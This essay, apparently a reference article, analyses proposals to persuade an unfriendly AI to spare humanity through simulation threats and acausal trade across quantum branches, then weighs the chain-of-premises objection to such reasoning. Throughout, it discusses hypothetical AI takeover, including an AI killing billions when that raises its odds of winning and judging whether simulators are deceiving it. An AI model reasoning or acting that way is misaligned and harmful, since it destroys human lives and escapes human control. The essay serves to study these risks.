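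Both comparisons are arguments against hoping that an AI will be a little bit kind. They are weaker against Matolcsi's plan, in which humans offer more than they ask for. Arnault might well give up $77.18 if he thought he had a good chance of getting $770 back.

### People killed during the takeover

An AI that accepted the whole argument might still kill billions of people before it could spare anyone. Suppose it is 90% sure that it is in the simulation, and that killing half of humanity would raise its chance of taking over by 0.1 percentage points. If it is in the simulation, the killing would lose it five of its ten planets, or 4.5 on average. If it is in the real world, the killing would slightly raise its chance of winning about 15 billion galaxies, a gain of 1.5 million galaxies on average. No reward on the scale Matolcsi has in mind could outweigh that. He expects that the AI wouldn't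 bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the plan wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win. He also takes seriously the possibility that the AI would dismiss simulators it has never seen and kill everyone.

Greenblatt's estimates for 2025 reflect both dangers. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and gives a 25% chance that everyone does. He attributes most of that 25% to the industrial expansion, which he thinks has a 15% chance of killing everyone. If people escape that, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative question, and the numbers are best read as a summary of his judgement.

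Soares and Yudkowsky are far more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. It treats survival scenarios in general as niche possibilities that shouldn't distract from the likely result, though it doesn't discuss simulations or acausal trade by name. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save him and leave him paralysed. Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong reason to put the chance that a takeover kills literally everyone below 80%. But he agrees that keeping only the Earth and losing the rest of the universe would be a huge tragedy, and he wants people to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

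## How much the successful branches could pay

Matolcsi's ten planets would be a trivial share of the resources of a civilisation that controls billions of galaxies. But an AI in another branch would compare the weight of the branches that give up resources with the weight of the branches where it has to make concessions. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that the successful branches are probably much too small to rescue anyone. He, Matolcsi and Greenblatt discussed the numbers for much of a very long thread.

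### The exchange rate

Let S be the combined weight of the branches where humanity succeeds, and F the combined weight of those where an unfriendly AI takes over. In the successful branches, humans give the AI a share x of everything they control. In the failed ones, the AI gives up a share y. If both sides control equal amounts and the AI values matter in proportion to its quantity and its branch weight, the AI gains Sx and loses Fy. It agrees only if

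y < (S/F)x

This is the condition for Nelson's trade, fb > (1 − f)c, rearranged to give an exchange rate. If S/F is 1/10, ten planets in the successful branches trade for one in the failed branches, so Matolcsi's offer just breaks even and he would have to offer slightly more.

Soares considered a much worse case, in which humanity succeeds only if 75 even-odds quantum events all go its way. S/F is then 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. He said that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers even if they paid with all their matter.

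*A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, out of some 6 × 10²² in the observable universe. The two figures fit the limits that Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because space is expanding, we can never affect anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, and less than 5% of the galaxies we can see are closer than that. Multiplying 2 × 10²¹ by 2.6 × 10⁻²³ gives about 0.05, so the survivors could buy a twentieth of a star. Soares was right, and 71 coincidences would have been enough to bring the amount below one star.

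But Matolcsi asked for a planet, and a twentieth of a star contains thousands of times as much matter as the Earth. The AI would lose more by delaying its expansion than by giving up a planet. By the estimates he used, a one-year delay would lose it between one part in five billion and one part in a hundred million of what it could reach, or between 4 × 10¹¹ and 2 × 10¹³ stars.

| S/F | Stars bought with everything | Stars bought with one ten-millionth |
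|---|---|---|
| **1/10** | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| **2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion** | 2 × 10¹² | 200,000 |
| **2⁻⁷⁵** | 0.05 | 0.000000005 |

If S/F is 1/10, one ten-millionth of humanity's resources just covers a year's delay even at the higher estimate. If S/F is one in a billion, all of humanity's resources would cover only the lower estimate. The plan therefore runs out of resources long before 75 coincidences. The limit is about 27 to 32 if the survivors give up everything, and about three to nine if they give up one ten-millionth. Matolcsi accepted that the trade becomes difficult at one in a billion if sparing people delays the AI by a year, and Greenblatt said much the same about one in ten billion. A one-month delay, which Greenblatt later thought more likely, would add three or four coincidences to each limit.

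An offer too small to cover the AI's whole loss might still save some people. If it covers 1% of the loss, the AI could use quantum coin tosses to spare people in 1% of its branches by weight. Soares raised this possibility, though he expected the fraction to be so small that nobody should care. Another participant thought the AI might instead keep humanity alive for a year rather than a billion years.

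### What a 20% chance of success means

Many people who worry about AI would put humanity's chance of success far above 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares answered that such a forecast expresses uncertainty, not the share of branches that succeed. He thought the outcome was probably "grossly overdetermined", meaning that nearly every branch starting from today ends the same way, and that a 20% chance of success reflects our uncertainty about whether that shared outcome is success or failure. He compared this to the chance that physicists are wrong about the speed of light limit, which may be more than one in a billion, though that doesn't mean one photon in a billion breaks it.

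Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that making AI safe is easy, so that 99.9% of branches succeed, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that only 2⁻⁷⁵ of them do. If it is easy, the successful branches have vast resources compared with the failed ones, but hardly anyone needs rescuing. If it is hard, almost everyone needs rescuing and the survivors can offer a twentieth of a star. Resources available under one hypothesis can't fund rescues needed under the other, so it would be a mistake to divide 20% by 80% and get an S/F of 1/4. An AI that has just taken over also has strong evidence that making AI safe is hard.

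Matolcsi found it implausible that the events of the next few years could already be so fully determined. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt production of advanced chips, or El Salvador's president might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. For S/F to be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, almost none of the many possible accidents like these could lead to success.

He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's view was hard to reconcile with his career. A tiny quantum accident some decades ago would have produced a sibling instead of Soares. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. Even that is about four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. A more recent accident could change the weather, sparing Soares an illness and giving him an extra week of work, which might lower the risk by one in ten trillion. Matolcsi said that if Soares's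 work achieves far less than this, Soares would do more good by paying for bed nets against malaria.

Soares replied that he works for the sake of the possible worlds where people's choices matter, while his claim about coincidences concerned worlds that are already doomed. This seems a good answer. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that the outcome is finely balanced, a 10% chance that success is nearly certain and an 80% chance that failure is. The first 10% makes safety work worthwhile, but it doesn't raise S/F in the worlds where failure is nearly certain. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument averaged over facts that might make Soares's work very useful or nearly useless. His argument is strong against anyone who thinks that no plausible world is finely balanced, but it sets no minimum for S/F in a doomed world.

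Soares chose the number 75 because it is roughly the point at which the successful branches could no longer trade for a star, not as an estimate of how doomed anyone is. His best guess was that a doomed world would now need more than 75 coincidences to be saved, but he had not thought about it in detail and said arguments could change his mind. As a very rough rule, he suggested that saving a doomed population takes about as many coincidences as the number of bits needed to specify a friendly AI, given what its people already know.

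### Counting from an earlier date

Matolcsi saw no reason to count only the branches that start from the present. Counting from 200 years ago would include histories with different people, different governments and perhaps far more careful AI developers. He thought the successful civilisations only had to resemble ours enough that his proposal was evidence they would make a similar one. He expected this to be common, because any civilisation unsure of success beforehand would have a reason to hedge.

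Soares agreed that an earlier date improves the odds. He thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, because they could change who was born, but that they would be much less likely to be enough if they could only start a few years ago.

If 1% of the branches since 1824 succeed, S/F is 1/99, and the survivors can get one planet in every failed branch by giving up slightly more than 99 planets in each of their own. This works even if every branch that separated from ours in the last ten years fails, provided that the survivors' offer covers all the failures since 1824. An earlier date adds both failures and successes, and only their ratio affects how many planets the survivors must give up. Matolcsi is therefore right about the arithmetic if the outcome was less settled in 1824 than it is today, but no starting date helps if the problem is too hard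 for any human civilisation.

The earlier date also changes which survivors would make the trade. A survivor whose branch split from ours last week would recognise the victims as himself and his friends, but if the outcome is already settled, there are hardly any such survivors. Survivors from a split in 1824 might be far more numerous, but nobody alive in our branch would exist in theirs. They would have to give up resources to save a great many strangers, whereas Matolcsi wanted to save his own friends.

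Soares thought people draw the boundary very narrowly. He had watched a friend lose a treat on a quantum coin toss and mourn that a different person would eat it. Greenblatt was more hopeful about branches that split 35 years ago. People over 50 would exist in both branches, and he thought they would care at least a tenth as much about the other versions of themselves and their families as they would without any split.

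Matolcsi hoped that our willingness to pay would be evidence that the survivors are willing too, so that our decision would help save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilisation that separated from ours long ago, but not for people who are genetically the same as those now alive.

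### Finding the right AI to pay

The survivors also have to decide what to offer. Soares pointed out that an AI might want giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips, and that the survivors may have trouble working out what killed people in other branches. One reader calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible AIs, far too many to give ten planets each.

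Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to pay every unfriendly AI. Each successful branch could spin what he called a quantum wheel and pay whichever AI came up. If there are N equally common kinds of unfriendly AI, each kind rules 1/N of the failed branches by weight and is paid by 1/N of the successful ones. The ratio between the two doesn't depend on N, just as the number of possible AIs cancelled out in Nelson's plan.

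This works only if the wheel contains the right AIs. Suppose the survivors can't distinguish the AIs that really arise from a much larger number that merely seem plausible, with 2ᵏ candidates for each real one. Only one payment in 2ᵏ then goes to an AI that rules anywhere, and the condition becomes

y < (S/F)x/2ᵏ

Every extra bit of uncertainty halves the payment that reaches a real AI. Soares illustrated the difficulty with gas that starts in the corner of a box and spreads out. Someone who measures its pressure and temperature much later can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but almost no plausible arrangement would return to the corner if run backwards, as the real one would. Similarly, a superintelligence might easily invent a plausible doomed civilisation but be unable to find one that exists in any branch of substantial weight.

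Surplus bits can shrink the budget enormously. Soares imagined that one branch in a billion succeeds, and that each successful branch picks a failed civilisation with 30 quantum coin tosses and devotes a millionth of its universe to helping it. If every pick is a civilisation that really failed, this buys 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, or about two million stars. But he thought 50 surplus bits would be a generous assumption even for a superintelligence, and that 1,000 was quite possible. With 50, the same survivors could buy only 0.002 of a star by giving up everything they own. Even if S/F were 1/10, giving up everything would buy only about 200,000 stars, far too few to cover a year's delay. With 1,000, they could buy practically nothing at any value of S/F.

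Matolcsi thought that simulations avoid the problem because the simulated AI doesn't have to want the same things as the real one. In his example, there are only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One of them is in a simulation, but neither knows which. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it gets ten real ones, but if the real AI does, it gets nothing. Both should give up the planet, so the simulators never have to find out what the real AI wants.

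Soares objected that the AIs in the example are simply told that they are equally likely to be real. An actual AI would reason that either physics produced its apparent history or somebody chose to simulate that history out of 2ᴺ plausible ones. It would be almost certain that it was real unless the simulators ran an exponentially large number of simulations.

Matolcsi answered that a young AI doesn't know which histories physics produces either. Suppose half of all branches succeed and each successful one runs two simulations. An AI that knows only this should give itself a two-thirds chance of being simulated. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. As far as the AI can tell, each detail is just as surprising in reality as in a simulation, so its estimate should stay at two thirds.

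Matolcsi then proposed a bet on the question, with a panel of judges to decide it. While the two were working out the terms, Soares accepted that his argument about surplus bits was wrong in this setting. The factor of 2ᵏ matters to an AI that knows its goals are among those that really arise. But an AI that knows no more than the simulators do about which goals really arise might be one of the surplus AIs, which exist only because somebody simulated them, and the deal is clearly good for those AIs. The simulators could also avoid guessing by hiding from an alien civilisation in their own part of the universe until it launched a real unfriendly AI, then offering that AI the deal.

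Soares still expected it to be hard in practice to deceive a superintelligence about whether it was in a real history. If the AI can tell, the discount returns and the simulators lose most of their purchasing power, except in deals with AIs they have actually found.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt proposed a different source of payment. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed could all adopt a policy of rescuing those that fail, as people buy insurance before they know who will fall ill. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover, whose inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If every planet that avoids a takeover pays to save the others, people die only if all three fail, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

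The improvement depends on the planets failing independently. If there is a 50% chance that one shared fact, such as the difficulty of the problem, decides the result for all three planets, the chance of survival is only about 69%. If a shared fact is certain to decide the result, the insurance does nothing. Soares thought the failures might well be "hypercorrelated", so that nearly every civilisation as incompetent as ours dies.

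Soares also doubted that competent civilisations would agree to join. He argued that nobody would share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The smoker may say that everyone would have agreed before they knew who had a tumour, but the others can answer that they never smoked. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. He compared the case to counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, in which an updateless player may still pay. Soares likened the insurance to a contract that becomes void if anyone thinks about it too hard, and answered that some knowledge is too closely tied to an agent's ability to reason for the agent to set it aside.

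Another participant thought this objection applied more to present-day humans than to the friendly AI that would do the trading. That AI could ignore one fact about how competent its makers were without impairing its reasoning. Its partners would then discount its resources by humanity's chance of success as estimated beforehand, perhaps 15%, instead of by 2⁻⁷⁵. This is the only way a personal probability could legitimately replace branch weight in the formula, and it requires updateless agents on both sides.

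Greenblatt's argument does not require failures to be independent. He thought that even in the worst tenth of the possibilities, more than 0.1% of the civilisations with prospects like ours would keep control of their futures. If each of these gave a millionth of its resources, the payment on behalf of the failed ones could be a billionth of a universe. That would cover the lower estimate of the cost of a year's delay but not the higher one. Soares, restating the proposal, divided the payment by another 1,000 to allow for distance, transaction costs and rival offers, which leaves a trillionth. This is too little to pay for even a month's delay, though it might be enough to pay an AI to scan people's brains and keep them as software.

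### Starting with recent branches

Matolcsi later suggested that trading could begin between branches that split recently, an idea he credited largely to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The first deal would be among the winners in all the branches that have split since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some of them groups of humans and others unfriendly AIs. Once they had learned to cooperate, they could bargain as a coalition with the winners from an earlier split, and then with those from still earlier ones.

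The release of ChatGPT is a useful starting date because traders who can't communicate have to choose the same group of partners independently, and they are more likely to agree on a famous event than on an arbitrary day. Branches that split recently also share most of their history, so their winners should find it easier to predict one another and would waste fewer resources on AIs that never existed.

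The disadvantage is that recent branches are also the most likely to share our fate. If S/F since 2022 is 2⁻⁷⁵, the first coalition consists almost entirely of unfriendly AIs, and the few humans in it have almost nothing to offer. Those AIs could then trade with branches that split off earlier, but for their own goals, so humans would again depend on someone in an earlier branch being willing to give up resources for them. An earlier starting date makes successful partners more likely but harder to predict, and nobody in the discussion estimated how these two effects balance.

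### What remained in dispute

After conceding the point about simulations, Soares maintained that the arrangement amounts to a sale to aliens. Simulators who have found a real unfriendly AI don't need to hide from it. They could offer it one star for a stored copy of the people it killed, then give those people a second star to live on. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep the copies.

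He expected this to lead to a strange future more often than a pleasant one, because many buyers would want humans for purposes of their own. Even the kind buyers would mostly act out of general benevolence, since few would check whether humanity would have done the same for them. He conceded that the share acting on a reciprocal bargain was not vanishingly small, although his earlier arguments had implied that it was. Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations of invented civilisations as well, though he didn't consider this a major disagreement. The simulations would give an AI a reason to behave well even after it had found no friendly aliens within reach.

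The two also disagreed about rival bidders. An AI in another failed branch might offer two planets' worth of paperclips in return for one planet's worth of staples, and its offer could beat the humans' if its branch had more weight than theirs. Matolcsi thought such bidders would rarely compete for the Earth itself. An AI that values all planets equally won't give more for Earth than it would for any other planet, while some humans would give a galaxy to save their own world.

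S/F for branches starting today also remained unknown. Greenblatt and Matolcsi thought it was far above 2⁻⁷⁵, while Soares thought it was probably below that in a doomed world.

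## The objection that each argument stacks one theory on another

The payment plan depends not only on the weight of the successful branches but also on other branches existing, the AI taking a remote offer seriously, and people who are already safe agreeing to pay. Alexander Kruel objected to this style of reasoning in 2010, long before Matolcsi and Soares debated it. Writing on LessWrong as XiXiDu, he asked supporters of the Singularity Institute how many of them could retrace the reasoning that had led them to donate. He saw a complicated set of estimates that supported each other and not much else, and called it "a castle in the air".

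His complaint is an early version of the chain objection, which is that a conclusion depending on many uncertain premises is much less probable than any one of them.

### The exchange in 2010

Kruel mainly criticized the institute's case that superhuman AI is dangerous, and he used many-worlds as an example of the reasoning he distrusted. He accepted that many-worlds might be the only consistent interpretation of quantum mechanics without magic. But he doubted that anyone should base further estimates on it without more evidence, and compared doing so to running up a debt.

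Yudkowsky answered that anyone who read his posts on quantum mechanics would find many-worlds "nailed down with shocking solidity". He complained that Kruel had raised several small doubts, and asked him to name one point where the existing argument failed.

Another commenter asked whether each link in the chain was so close to certain that the whole chain was too, or whether the reasoning was more like a web, which can lose a strand and still hold. Yudkowsky replied that the positive arguments are short, and that most of the length comes from answering bad counterarguments. He called his main claims "antipredictions", which sound bold only to people who started out expecting something too specific. For example, there is no particular reason for an artificial mind to run at human speed. He said many-worlds just takes Schrödinger's equation at face value.

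Yudkowsky's defence is reasonable for the claims he listed, but it doesn't extend to the proposals about branches. Matolcsi's plan relies on an ordinary but risky prediction that an AI will do something very specific, which is to bind itself permanently before it investigates whether it is in a simulation. Yudkowsky also rejected Roko's argument, so he was not defending everything that people have built on his ideas.

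Even on many-worlds, he didn't persuade everyone. One commenter found his explanation convincing but still held back, because an amateur in physics who hears only one side can't tell what it leaves out. Another put the probability of many-worlds at 80%. A third recalled, without giving a source, that Hanson allowed about a 30% chance that many-worlds is false.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's side said that "many-worlds" in this debate meant only that the traditional collapse rule can't be right. That claim is much easier to defend, but it is too weak to support the proposals. Bohmian mechanics also has no collapse, yet it has only one world, so refuting collapse doesn't show that there are people in other branches to rescue or trade with.

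### Kruel's four premises

In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, Kruel later combined several of these ideas in one sentence, in which someone proposes to save the universe by building a self-improving AI that works out what humanity wants, "while acausally trading with other superhuman intelligences across the multiverse". He admitted that the sentence was contrived but said that people associated with the institute held each of the beliefs in it. This is the nearest match to the objection discussed here, as nobody seems to have published a version of it that names both branch interference and trade with unfriendly AI.

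He listed four premises that the sentence needs: many-worlds, timeless decision theory, an intelligence explosion (in which an AI keeps improving its own ability to improve itself), and "belief in the implied invisible". The last is the principle that people may believe in things nobody can observe if a theory they accept implies them. Kruel gave it in symbols. If P(Y|X) ≈ 1, then

P(X and Y) ≈ P(X)

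This premise therefore adds almost no risk of error to the argument. If many-worlds is true and Ana's detector read 1, it follows that there is also a branch in which it read 0.

One reader objected that acausal trade doesn't obviously need many-worlds, since some decision theories can make sense of it in a single world. The reader added that the institute might want to build a "seed" AI, one that improves itself, without wanting to trade acausally, and that acausal trade wasn't obviously important to the institute's main argument. Both points seem right. A sentence that joins several beliefs with "while" is less probable than any one of them, but a person can reject the sentence and still hold most of the beliefs. The chain objection applies only when a single conclusion needs all the premises.

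Kruel knew that the wording of a claim can hide its structure. In his example, Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, if she is thirsty or if she needs a coffee machine. Three separate reasons make the purchase sound likely, but she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. A commenter pointed out that anyone can rewrite a claim like this as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements. The useful version includes both: Mary has money, the shop is open, and at least one of the three reasons applies.

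In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Kruel said he had written most of his posts and comments "in a tearing hurry". He offered to put replies endorsed by the institute, by then called MIRI, at the top of any of his blog posts.

### The arithmetic

The probability that n premises are all true is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that one premise is true given that all the earlier ones are. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, and ten factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.11. For a ten-premise argument to reach even odds, its factors have to average about 0.93.

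This rule is a theorem, so the only dispute is about which numbers to put in. The separate probabilities of the premises don't determine the probability that all of them are true. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 0.9, if they always fail together, or as low as zero, if exactly one always fails. The figure of 0.35 assumes independence. Kruel also made a safer claim that doesn't need this assumption, which is that a prediction is no more probable than the things it requires.

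A critic can avoid the arithmetic by attacking one link, as Yudkowsky had asked. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, takes this approach to an argument by the writer Scott Alexander, in which civilisations in causally separate universes simulate each other, align their values and unite into a godlike entity. Heinen questions whether anyone could distinguish a simulated universe from a real one, and argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. If that is correct, the other links don't matter. But programs that read each other's code can cooperate by finding proofs, without running a simulation, so a general argument for impossibility would have to show that nothing similar could work between universes.

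### What each proposal needs

| Premise | Proposals that need it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoherence** | All those about separate branches | Experiments, very strongly |
| **Other branches exist** | Mangled worlds, the Everett phone, splitting the timeline; Matolcsi's payment, if the aim is to rescue people who really exist | Philosophical argument; the main single-world rivals fit the same experiments |
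| **Leftover interference can overwhelm a small branch** | Mangled worlds | Incomplete calculations |
| **Quantum mechanics is slightly nonlinear** | The Everett phone | Nothing so far; the tests found no effect |
| **An unfriendly AI could take power** | Nelson's promise, Matolcsi's payment, threats from unfriendly AIs | Forecasts |
| **The AI acts on the chance that it is in a simulation** | Nelson's promise, Matolcsi's payment | Philosophical argument; mixed results from current models |
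| **Agents may choose as if they set what a distant agent does** | Acausal threats, trade without simulations | Philosophical argument |
| **People today can tell a future AI's real threat from a bluff** | Acausal threats against people alive now | Nothing |
| **Someone later keeps a costly promise or threat** | Nelson's promise, Matolcsi's payment, acausal threats | Comparison with human promises |
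| **Successful branches have enough weight** | Matolcsi's payment | Disputed estimates |
| **A large donation does disproportionately more good** | Roko's lottery | Depends on the charity |
| **Value is not proportional to branch weight or number of planets** | Splitting the timeline, Matolcsi's payment | Moral judgement |

No premise in the table supports every proposal. If many-worlds is false, Nelson's promise could still work, because it relies on the AI's uncertainty about its own situation. If causal decision theory is correct, acausal threats fail, but mangled worlds and the Everett phone are unaffected. Refuting one proposal therefore may not weaken another.

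Decoherence is the only premise here with strong experimental support, and hardly anyone disputes it. Most premises that several proposals share are philosophical, and no current experiment would settle them. Premises specific to one proposal, such as how strong the leftover interference is, can more often be checked by calculation or measurement. The table is therefore more useful than one overall probability, because it shows where further research could change the answer.

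Defenders of long arguments have three main replies to the chain objection. Mangled worlds and Matolcsi's payment are good test cases because the first is mostly about physics and the second mostly about choices.

### Premises that are not independent

Suppose a jar holds 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The chance that the first bean is blue is one third, and so is the chance that all 100 are blue. Multiplying together a factor of one third for each bean would wrongly give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. One blue bean shows that the rest are blue, so every factor after the first should be 1.

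Some steps in Matolcsi's plan are correlated. The AI has to take simulations seriously, guess that humans would reward it, and commit itself before investigating. Suppose half of all possible AIs are reflective enough to have an independent 90% chance of doing each of these, while the other half have only a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the actual chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or about 36.5%.

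But dependence can also make the result smaller. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that AI safety is so easy that 99.9% of branches succeed, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that almost none do. The chance of a takeover is then 80%, and the chance that the successful branches have enough resources to trade for a rescue is 20%. Multiplying these gives 16%, which is 800 times too high, because a takeover has only a 0.1% chance of happening if safety is easy. The chance that a takeover happens and the successful branches can trade for a rescue is therefore 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%.

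If half of the 20% goes instead to a finely balanced world, where success and failure split the weight evenly, the correct figure rises to about 5%. Nearly all of the plan's chance of working then comes from that case. So although the premises are correlated, the correlation doesn't generally favour the plan.

The premises of mangled worlds depend on each other in a subtler way. Hanson needs interference to destroy small branches, and he needs the cutoff size to fall in the right range. If branches below some cutoff do disappear, and counting the survivors gives the correct probabilities, then the cutoff must be about where he says, because experiments agree with the Born rule. So the second premise looks almost certain once we accept the first.

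However, the evidence that makes the second premise more probable also counts against the first. Suppose that before looking at any experiments, someone gives mangling a 50% chance, and gives the cutoff a 10% chance of falling in the right place if mangling occurs. The alternative is that there is no mangling and weight simply is probability, which predicts the Born rule with certainty. After seeing that the rule holds, she should give mangling a probability of

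0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Given mangling, the probability of the cutoff's position has risen from 10% to nearly 100%, but the probability of mangling itself has fallen from 50% to 9%. The unlikely link still makes the proposal less probable, but the reduction now comes at an earlier step in the argument.

### More than one route to the conclusion

A list of requirements also exaggerates the difficulty if some of them are optional. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two ways of setting out the same question, the danger from AI. Joseph Carlsmith described six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to occur, while Soares described several conditions, any one of which could cause it.

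Suppose there is a 20% chance that people in successful branches could and would carry out their side of the trade. The AI might respond because it suspects it is in a simulation, or because it follows a logical decision theory and predicts that they will do so. If each of these has an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 51%. The plan then has a 0.2 × 0.51, or about 10%, chance of working, compared with 6% if it had only one route. Adding more such routes could not raise the total above 20%, because they all depend on people in successful branches carrying out their side.

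An AI might spare people out of slight kindness or because of a trade with aliens. These possibilities make human survival more likely, but they don't support the claim that a promise made today would save anyone.

Mangled worlds also has an alternative, Weidner's modified Schrödinger equation, which would make very small branches vanish without any interference between branches. Both theories count toward the probability that small branches disappear. But Weidner's theory doesn't make Hanson's mechanism more likely, and it is itself unlikely because it requires new physics.

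Avoiding one premise can mean adding several others. A forum question, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, starts from the view that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough for it to threaten them. The writer then imagines an alien who controls a friendly superintelligence and uses it to simulate other branches, including the reader's. For this to work, the alien has to exist, the AI has to obey it, the reader has to be in one of its simulations, and the alien has to want to extort people.

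Adding up routes can also mislead, in the opposite direction from multiplying stages, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. Suppose someone lists 20 independent ways in which an unfriendly AI might be persuaded to spare humanity, and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 64%. If the correct figure for each is 0.5%, that chance falls below 10%. People have trouble feeling the difference between 5% and 0.5%, so a long list of routes can make nearly anything look probable.

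### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He described six stages Trump had to survive, from a "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky used this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe three mistakes: people multiply separate probabilities instead of conditional ones, they ignore alternative routes, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. Because of the third mistake, a sceptic can make nearly anything look unlikely by adding stages.

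The first mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know the rule. If Trump had already won four contests that Silver thought he would probably lose, Silver's picture of the voters was probably wrong, and the later stages should have looked much easier. Yudkowsky thinks people who only imagine such a surprise find it hard to revise their views as much as they would after seeing it. One of Silver's stages also turned out to be unnecessary. According to the reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth.

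Reluctance to assign high probabilities can greatly lower the estimate for an event that is split into many steps. Suppose an event has a correct probability of 90%, and a critic divides it into 24 steps. A cautious person might give each step 95%, which sounds confident, but multiplying the steps together gives only 29%. The steps would have to average 99.6% to yield 90%, and most people would feel reckless giving that number 24 times.

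Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning, but he goes too far in advising everyone else to avoid it. His second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death would later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

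Kaufman also denied that he was a motivated sceptic. He said he had wanted the method to work, had chosen a threshold before doing the calculation, and would have signed up if the answer had been above it. He conceded that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. His estimate assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and simulating it. He put the chance of reviving the body physically at under 0.1%. Some people had suggested that being frozen might make other universes more likely to copy a person into them, which he thought even less likely.

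Businesses commonly use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. Kaufman says it works fairly well there, and much better than guessing the total directly. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, said its best forecasters used the method all the time. But a business can count how many people complete each step and correct its estimates. Nobody can do this for trades between branches, so the method's success in business only weakly supports using it here.

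Hanson himself supplied most of the steps for mangled worlds, one of the two test cases, so a sceptic who lists them is not padding the argument. The number of steps depends on what Hanson is trying to show. Small branches are destroyed only if many-worlds is true, decoherence levels off above zero, and large branches can drive small ones. At 70% each, these three steps multiply to 34%. To derive the Born rule, he also needs his four further assumptions about how mangling happens and how slowly our branch decoheres. Seven steps at 70% multiply to 8%. It would be a mistake to use the 8% figure against the simpler claim that small branches are destroyed.

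The payment plan is easier to pad with extra steps. A critic could list separately that the AI thinks about simulations, considers humans as possible simulators, believes they would pay, and judges the payment large enough, though an AI capable of the last would almost certainly have done the first. Grouping the steps and estimating again can reveal padding. Someone who gives 80% to each of twelve small steps gets about 7% overall. If the same person gives 70% to each of three groups of four steps, the result is about 34%. The two sets of judgements contradict each other, so at least one needs correcting, though the comparison doesn't show which.

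Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had recognised the difficulty by June 2011. In an interview that Kruel quotes, he said that people can rephrase any prediction to sound like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions, but he still thought that the case for the Singularity Institute's work needed a large number of questionable things to be true. These views are compatible because a long list of conditions doesn't refute a plan, but some plans do have many ways to fail, whether or not their supporters count them.

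### Whether a good fit is evidence

Kruel didn't deny that the claims were consistent with each other, but he argued that a consistent set of claims without outside support is fiction. A commenter on his later post disagreed, arguing that plausible reasoning is also evidence and that no sharp line separates it from observation. On this view, someone who doubts an inference should give it a low probability instead of objecting to speculation in general.

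The answer depends on where the claims came from. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of having happened, and a witness is ten times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the probability to about 9%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 50%. But if the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability stays at about 9%, however well the two accounts match.

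Much of the agreement between these proposals does not come from independent discovery. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi traces the idea of restraining an AI through simulations to Nelson's 2007 message, then to Bostrom's "anthropic capture" and to repeated discussions on LessWrong. The later writers could read the earlier versions. Their agreement still suggests that the idea is worth discussing.

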